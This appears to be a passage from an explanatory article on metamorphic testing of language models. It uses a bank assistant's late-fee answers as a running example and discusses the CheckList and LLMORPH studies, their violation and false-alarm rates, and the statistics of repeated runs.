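One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If the network is large and the program reports a distance of 34, a tester can't easily tell whether a shorter route exists. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so the tester can swap the points and run the program again. If it now reports 31, at least one answer is wrong. The tester can also pick a point on the reported route, ask for its shortest distance from each end, and check that the two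 distances add up to 34.

These checks still require some knowledge of the problem. In a network with one-way streets, the distance between two points can depend on the direction of travel, so swapping the points would produce false alarms.

Chen and colleagues also wanted testers to make more use of the tests that a program passes, which people usually set aside. Another of their programs looks up a number's position in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. A programming error makes it skip an entry whenever it moves to the upper half of the list. It correctly returns position 6 for 25, but only by luck. Testing the neighbours of 25 exposes the error, because the program reports that neither 18 nor 40 is in the list.

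### Four relations for the bank's assistant

A metamorphic test begins with a source input, which can be any input the tester has. The tester changes it to make a follow-up input. A metamorphic relation states how the outputs must be related when the inputs are related in a given way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication, which for two inputs is

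R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

where f(x) is the system's output for input x. For paraphrases, R_in says that x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, and R_out says that the two outputs are the same. A pair of inputs that satisfies R_in but whose outputs don't satisfy R_out is a violation.

A test has four steps, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe them in a survey of the field, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*:

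1. Choose a source input.
2. Change it to produce a follow-up input.
3. Run the system on both.
4. Check whether the outputs satisfy the relation.

Suppose the bank charges holders of student accounts half the standard late fee. The source input is "What is the late fee on a standard account?", and the testers extract the fee from each reply. They could use these four relations:

| Change | Follow-up input | Fee in the reply |
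|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | How much does the bank charge for paying late on a standard account? | Must stay the same |
| Typing error | Waht is the late fe on a standard account? | Must stay the same |
| Irrelevant sentence | I like the new app. What is the late fee on a standard account? | Must stay the same |
| Account type | What is the late fee on a student account? | Must be half |

Suppose the assistant answers $25 to the source input and $25, $35, $25 and $25 to the four follow-ups. The follow-ups for the typing error and the account type are violations. The testers can find both without knowing that the standard fee is $25, but they need to know the rule about student accounts.

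An assistant that replied "$25" to every message would satisfy the first three relations. Only the change of account type would expose it, so a tester should include some changes that require a different answer. The testers also have to decide how strict each relation should be. If they required only that the student fee be lower, the test would still work if the discount changed, but an incorrect student fee of $20 would pass.

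Some useful relations require one answer to contain the other, rather than requiring the same answer or a particular new one. If a customer asks for her payments in March and then for her March payments over $100, every payment in the second list should also be in the first. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes a system that tests database queries by checking whether one set of results contains the other.

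### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted metamorphic tests to language software in a method called CheckList, which has three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. An invariance test changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the output, like the bank's paraphrases and typing errors. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction or to a known answer, like the change of account type. Invariance and directional tests don't need labels (correct answers that people recorded in advance), so testers can run them on any text they have.

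The team applied CheckList to commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that rate how positive a text is, and to two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. On tweets addressed to airlines, swapping two neighbouring characters changed the result in 4% to 10% of tests across the five systems. Replacing a place name, such as Cuba with Canada, changed the result in 6% to 21% of tests. In one directional test, the team added a negative phrase such as "You are lame." and counted a failure if the text's rating became more positive by over 0.1. Google's service failed 34.6% of these tests, and the other four systems failed between 0% and 13.2%.

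The labelled tests revealed a problem that the invariance tests would mostly have missed. Google's service failed on 90.4% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which it should have rated positive or neutral. If adding a typo to such a sentence didn't change the wrong rating, the service would pass an invariance test.

In a study with practitioners, those who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) later applied the method to models that learn a task from a few examples in the prompt.

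### LLMORPH

The largest of these studies on large language models is by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language tasks, and collected 191 different relations from them, most of which require the output to stay the same. They built LLMORPH, a tool that implements 36 of the relations, and used it to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model based on Mixtral. These models are now old, so the study's findings about the method are more useful than its error rates.

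The team used four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. They drew 1,000 inputs for each task from existing datasets. They used simple software for changes such as added spaces, and Hermes 2 for more complex ones such as paraphrases. They never changed the instructions to the model under test, so the study covers rewordings of items but not of prompt templates.

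A test group is a source input with its follow-up inputs. Cho and colleagues report running 561,267 groups, although the groups in their results tables add up to 549,548. On average, 18% of groups were violations. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes 2. By task, it ranged from 12% for answering questions to 32% for naming relations. The differences between metamorphic relations were much larger:

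| Change to the text | Required output | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence at the end | Same | 11% |
| Extra spaces | Same | 12% |
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| Typing errors | Same | 21% |
| Words replaced with antonyms | Different | 27% |
| Keywords removed | Different | 39% |
| Two names swapped in a one-way relation | Opposite | 80% |

Two relations had violation rates that rounded to zero. One of them requires that if statement A implies both B and C, the model must not label B and C as contradictory. This rules out only one of three possible answers, so a model can give many wrong answers without violating the relation.

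### False alarms

A violation can come from a faulty test instead of a wrong answer. To find out how often this happened, three members of the team inspected 967 violations, taking three at random from each combination of model, task and relation. They judged 62% to be real errors and 38% to be false alarms. They split the violations among themselves and report no measure of agreement. The tool's paper, *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task.

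Multiplying the average violation rate by the 62% suggests that about 11% of all groups revealed a real error (0.18 × 0.62). This estimate is rough because the sample gave relations with few violations as much weight as those with many.

Most false alarms came from changing the input too much or too little. In one case, a supposed misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Other false alarms came from comparing outputs. LLMORPH compared free-text answers using embeddings and counted two as the same if their similarity was at least 0.8. This often failed to match "unknown" with other ways of saying that the passage doesn't give the answer, which caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering. LLMORPH would also report an error if a model, asked how Charles I and Charles II were related, correctly answered "son" once and "successor"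 the next time.

Cho and colleagues note that earlier metamorphic tests of language software had similar false-alarm rates, reported at 0% to 57%. Large language models therefore don't seem to have made false alarms much more common, but false alarms remain a problem even when these models write the follow-up inputs.

### Comparison with labelled tests

The four datasets came with correct answers, so the team could also check whether each source output was right:

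| | Source output correct | Source output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Violation | 11% | 10% |

(The shares are averages over the results by relation, task and model, which is why the violations add up to 21% here and not 18%.)

The source output was wrong in 37% of groups, but only 10% of groups had both a wrong source output and a violation, so the method missed nearly three quarters of the wrong outputs. It did worse in question answering, where about 24% of the source answers were wrong and only about one in eight of those led to a violation.

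A violation is also only weak evidence that the source output is wrong, raising the probability from 37% to about 48% (10/21).

Checking answers against labels also produces false alarms. When the models were asked to name relations, their answers did not match the label in 87% of groups, partly because the dataset gives one label where several answers would be right. Leaving that task out would considerably lower the share of answers counted as wrong.

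Cho and colleagues emphasise the 11% of groups in which the source output was correct but the relation was violated, which they describe as faults that labelled tests miss. But they used the labels to grade only the source outputs. Most of the relations require the answer to stay the same, so a tester who has the source's label can also use it to grade the follow-up. The 11% is therefore mainly evidence for testing a second phrasing, and it includes some false alarms. Metamorphic relations are most useful when neither input has a label.

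### Choosing which words to change

A tester who changes words at random will often change words that hardly affect the model's answer. Chen and Besenk, whose checks on meaning and fluency came up earlier, tried to aim the changes better. They estimated how important each word was by hiding it and measuring how far the model's score for its answer fell:

importance of word w = score with w − score without w

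In the review "The acting was superb, but the plot was weak", the word "superb" had an importance of 0.82. A language model then replaced it with the weaker word "good", a change that should not affect the review's classification. In other tests, the language model inserted a misleading word taken from texts the classifier had got wrong.

Chen and Besenk tested four small classifiers, each with at most half a billion parameters, that they had trained to sort film reviews, news articles or software issue reports. They used only source texts that the classifier had sorted correctly, so if a valid change altered the classification, the new answer had to be the wrong one. This avoided one of the uncertainties in LLMORPH.

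Chen and Besenk report that their method produced 2.30 times as many verified failures as simpler methods. A verified failure is a changed answer on a text that passed the automatic checks. The figure matches the ratio of their method's failure rate, 3.70%, to the average rate for three simpler methods, 1.61%. The simpler methods deleted a word, put a misleading word at the start, or inserted a word at random.

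Most of this improvement came from having a language model write the changes, and choosing the words by importance added little. The rate was 4.63% when the language model weakened the most important word and 3.91% when it weakened a random one. For inserted words, the rates were 2.76% and 2.67%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Their results also show that violations can be misleading when the changes to the text are not checked. For one classifier of film reviews, deleting the most important word changed 17.57% of the answers, but the rate fell to 1.71% after the checks. Deleting "superb" from a short review can remove the only sign that it is positive, in which case a changed answer is reasonable. Human judges found only 19% of the texts with deleted words both fluent and true to the original label, compared with 74% of those in which the language model had weakened or removed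 a word.

The better changes took longer to produce and check, averaging 4.71 seconds each, compared with 0.22 seconds for the simpler methods. If the failure rates are shares of all changes tried, the simpler methods found about nine times as many verified failures per second. But people would reject more of those failures, so the language model may still be the better choice when staff time costs more than computing time.

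### Errors that the relations miss

The bank's assistant may wrongly give the late fee as $35 in reply to the paraphrase, the misspelled question and the question with an irrelevant sentence. It may also halve that figure correctly and tell students that they pay $17.50. All four relations then hold, although every answer is wrong. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes the same weakness in tests for invented facts, which miss an error if the model repeats it under every wording.

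Relations also miss any failure that their changes don't trigger. The bank's four relations don't test how the model handles customers who write in Spanish, or a question at the end of a long conversation. According to the survey, which covers 93 studies up to April 2026, most research on metamorphic testing of language models has looked at single prompts or isolated outputs. Methods for conversations and tool-using agents exist but remain fragmented.

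Adding relations helps only if they are valid. According to the survey, relations that are too weak miss important failures, and relations that are too strong raise false alarms. The same change can be valid for one kind of output and invalid for another. Replacing "good" with "excellent" in a review shouldn't change whether the review counts as positive, but it should probably raise a numerical rating. Language models can suggest new relations, but some of their suggestions sound plausible and are wrong.

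### Finding the wrong answer

When two outputs break a relation, someone still has to work out which one is wrong. The LLMORPH tool paper gives an example in which GPT-4o had to say which geological features glaciers form, using only a sentence that said the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque. GPT-4o answered "unknown", but when the tool added some spaces, it answered "cirque".

Cho and colleagues count "unknown" as correct because, they say, cirques form glaciers and not the other way round. But glaciers do carve out cirques, so "cirque" would be a reasonable answer from general knowledge. "Unknown" is still the better answer because the model had to rely on the sentence alone, and the sentence doesn't say that glaciers carve cirques. It takes careful reading to see that only "unknown" follows the instructions.

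The bank can easily resolve the difference between $25 and $35. But if two replies decline to give investment advice in different ways, both may be acceptable, in which case the violation is a false alarm.

### Random outputs

With a model that samples its replies, a single violation may be due to chance. Cho and colleagues took the 99,099 groups that had produced a violation and ran each one nine more times. Only 28% violated the relation in all ten runs, and 62% did so in more than half. The team concludes that randomness isn't a major concern. But the other 38% satisfied the relation at least as often as they broke it, so a tester who ran one of those groups again could easily have seen no violation. The team didn't rerun the groups that had passed, so the study doesn't show how many of them would have failed on another run.

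An error that occurs in three runs out of ten still affects customers, but the tester needs to know whether the change in the input caused it.

Testers can check whether a difference between answers is due to chance by comparing how often each answer occurs under each phrasing. If $25 appears in 9 of 10 replies to the source input and 7 of 10 replies to the follow-up, chance could easily explain the difference. If it appears in 45 of 50 replies and then in 36 of 50, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

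A tester who makes 1,000 such comparisons should use a stricter criterion than the usual 5%, which would produce about 50 violations by chance. One simple correction is to divide 5% by the number of comparisons, so that a difference counts as a violation only if chance would produce one at least that large at most 0.005% of the time.

Finding no significant difference also doesn't show that the relation holds, because there may have been too few runs to detect one. If the assistant says $25 about 90% of the time under both phrasings, it takes around 280 runs of each to estimate the difference to within 5 percentage points. The survey describes one system for testing agents that handles this by reporting each result as pass, fail or inconclusive.

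According to the survey, existing studies often run each test only once or a few times, which may be too few for reliable conclusions. Many also don't record details such as the model version, sampling settings and number of runs. Zheng and colleagues recommend repeated runs and significance tests, but acknowledge that the extra model calls and human checks can make large tests slow and expensive.

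### What a clean result adds

Suppose testers have graded the assistant's reply to "What is the late fee?" as correct, and the assistant gives the same fee when asked a valid paraphrase. The second reply is then correct too, so the test has checked the uniformity assumption for this pair of phrasings. But the bank would have learned the same thing by comparing the second reply with the correct fee, $25. The result supports conclusions about untested phrasings only to the extent that a sample of tested phrasings does.

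Relations can tell the bank more about messages that have no labels. Let D be the share of pairs that give different answers when the answers should be the same. If the paraphrases and comparisons are valid, at least one answer in each of these pairs is wrong, so

error rate over all replies ≥ D/2

If 6% of pairs disagree, at least 3% of the replies are wrong. The disagreement rate sets no upper limit on errors, because both replies in a matching pair may be wrong. A result of D = 0 therefore shows that the assistant was consistent on the pairs tested, but not that it was accurate.

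The bank can fill this gap by combining relations with a smaller number of labels. Suppose the testers draw 2,000 random customer messages and reword each one once. The answers disagree in 120 pairs, or 6%. Clerks read these pairs and find 40 false alarms, leaving 80 real disagreements, or 4% of the total. The clerks also grade a separate random sample of 300 replies to the original messages and find that 90% are correct.

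A reply that was right for the original and wrong for the rewording would make the pair disagree, so this can have happened in at most 4% of pairs. If the comparison of answers missed no real differences, then

P(rewording fails, given that the original passed) ≤ 0.04/0.90

or about 4.4%. The clerks have read 540 replies instead of 4,000. The figure is an estimate with its own sampling error, and it applies only to the kind of rewording that the testers used.

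The 300 graded replies have to come from all the messages, including those whose pairs agreed. Cho and colleagues suggest using violations to decide which inputs people should label, which finds errors with little effort. But an accuracy estimate based on inputs chosen this way would be badly misleading, because most of the wrong source answers in their results were in groups without a violation.

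Relations can also be used to compare two versions of a system. If the bank edits its prompt template and the violation rate on the same 2,000 pairs rises from 6% to 9%, the increase is too large to be due to chance. Faulty rewordings are less of a problem here because both versions receive the same ones. Cho and colleagues suggest running this check automatically after every change to a model or its prompts.

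Chen and colleagues had already proposed in 1998 that relations could catch errors after a program's release, when nobody normally checks its outputs. The bank's software could reword each customer's question, send both versions to the assistant, and pass the conversation to a clerk if the answers gave different fees. This would at least double the number of model calls. It would stop some customers from getting a wrong fee, but it would miss cases where the assistant gave the same wrong fee of $35 both times.
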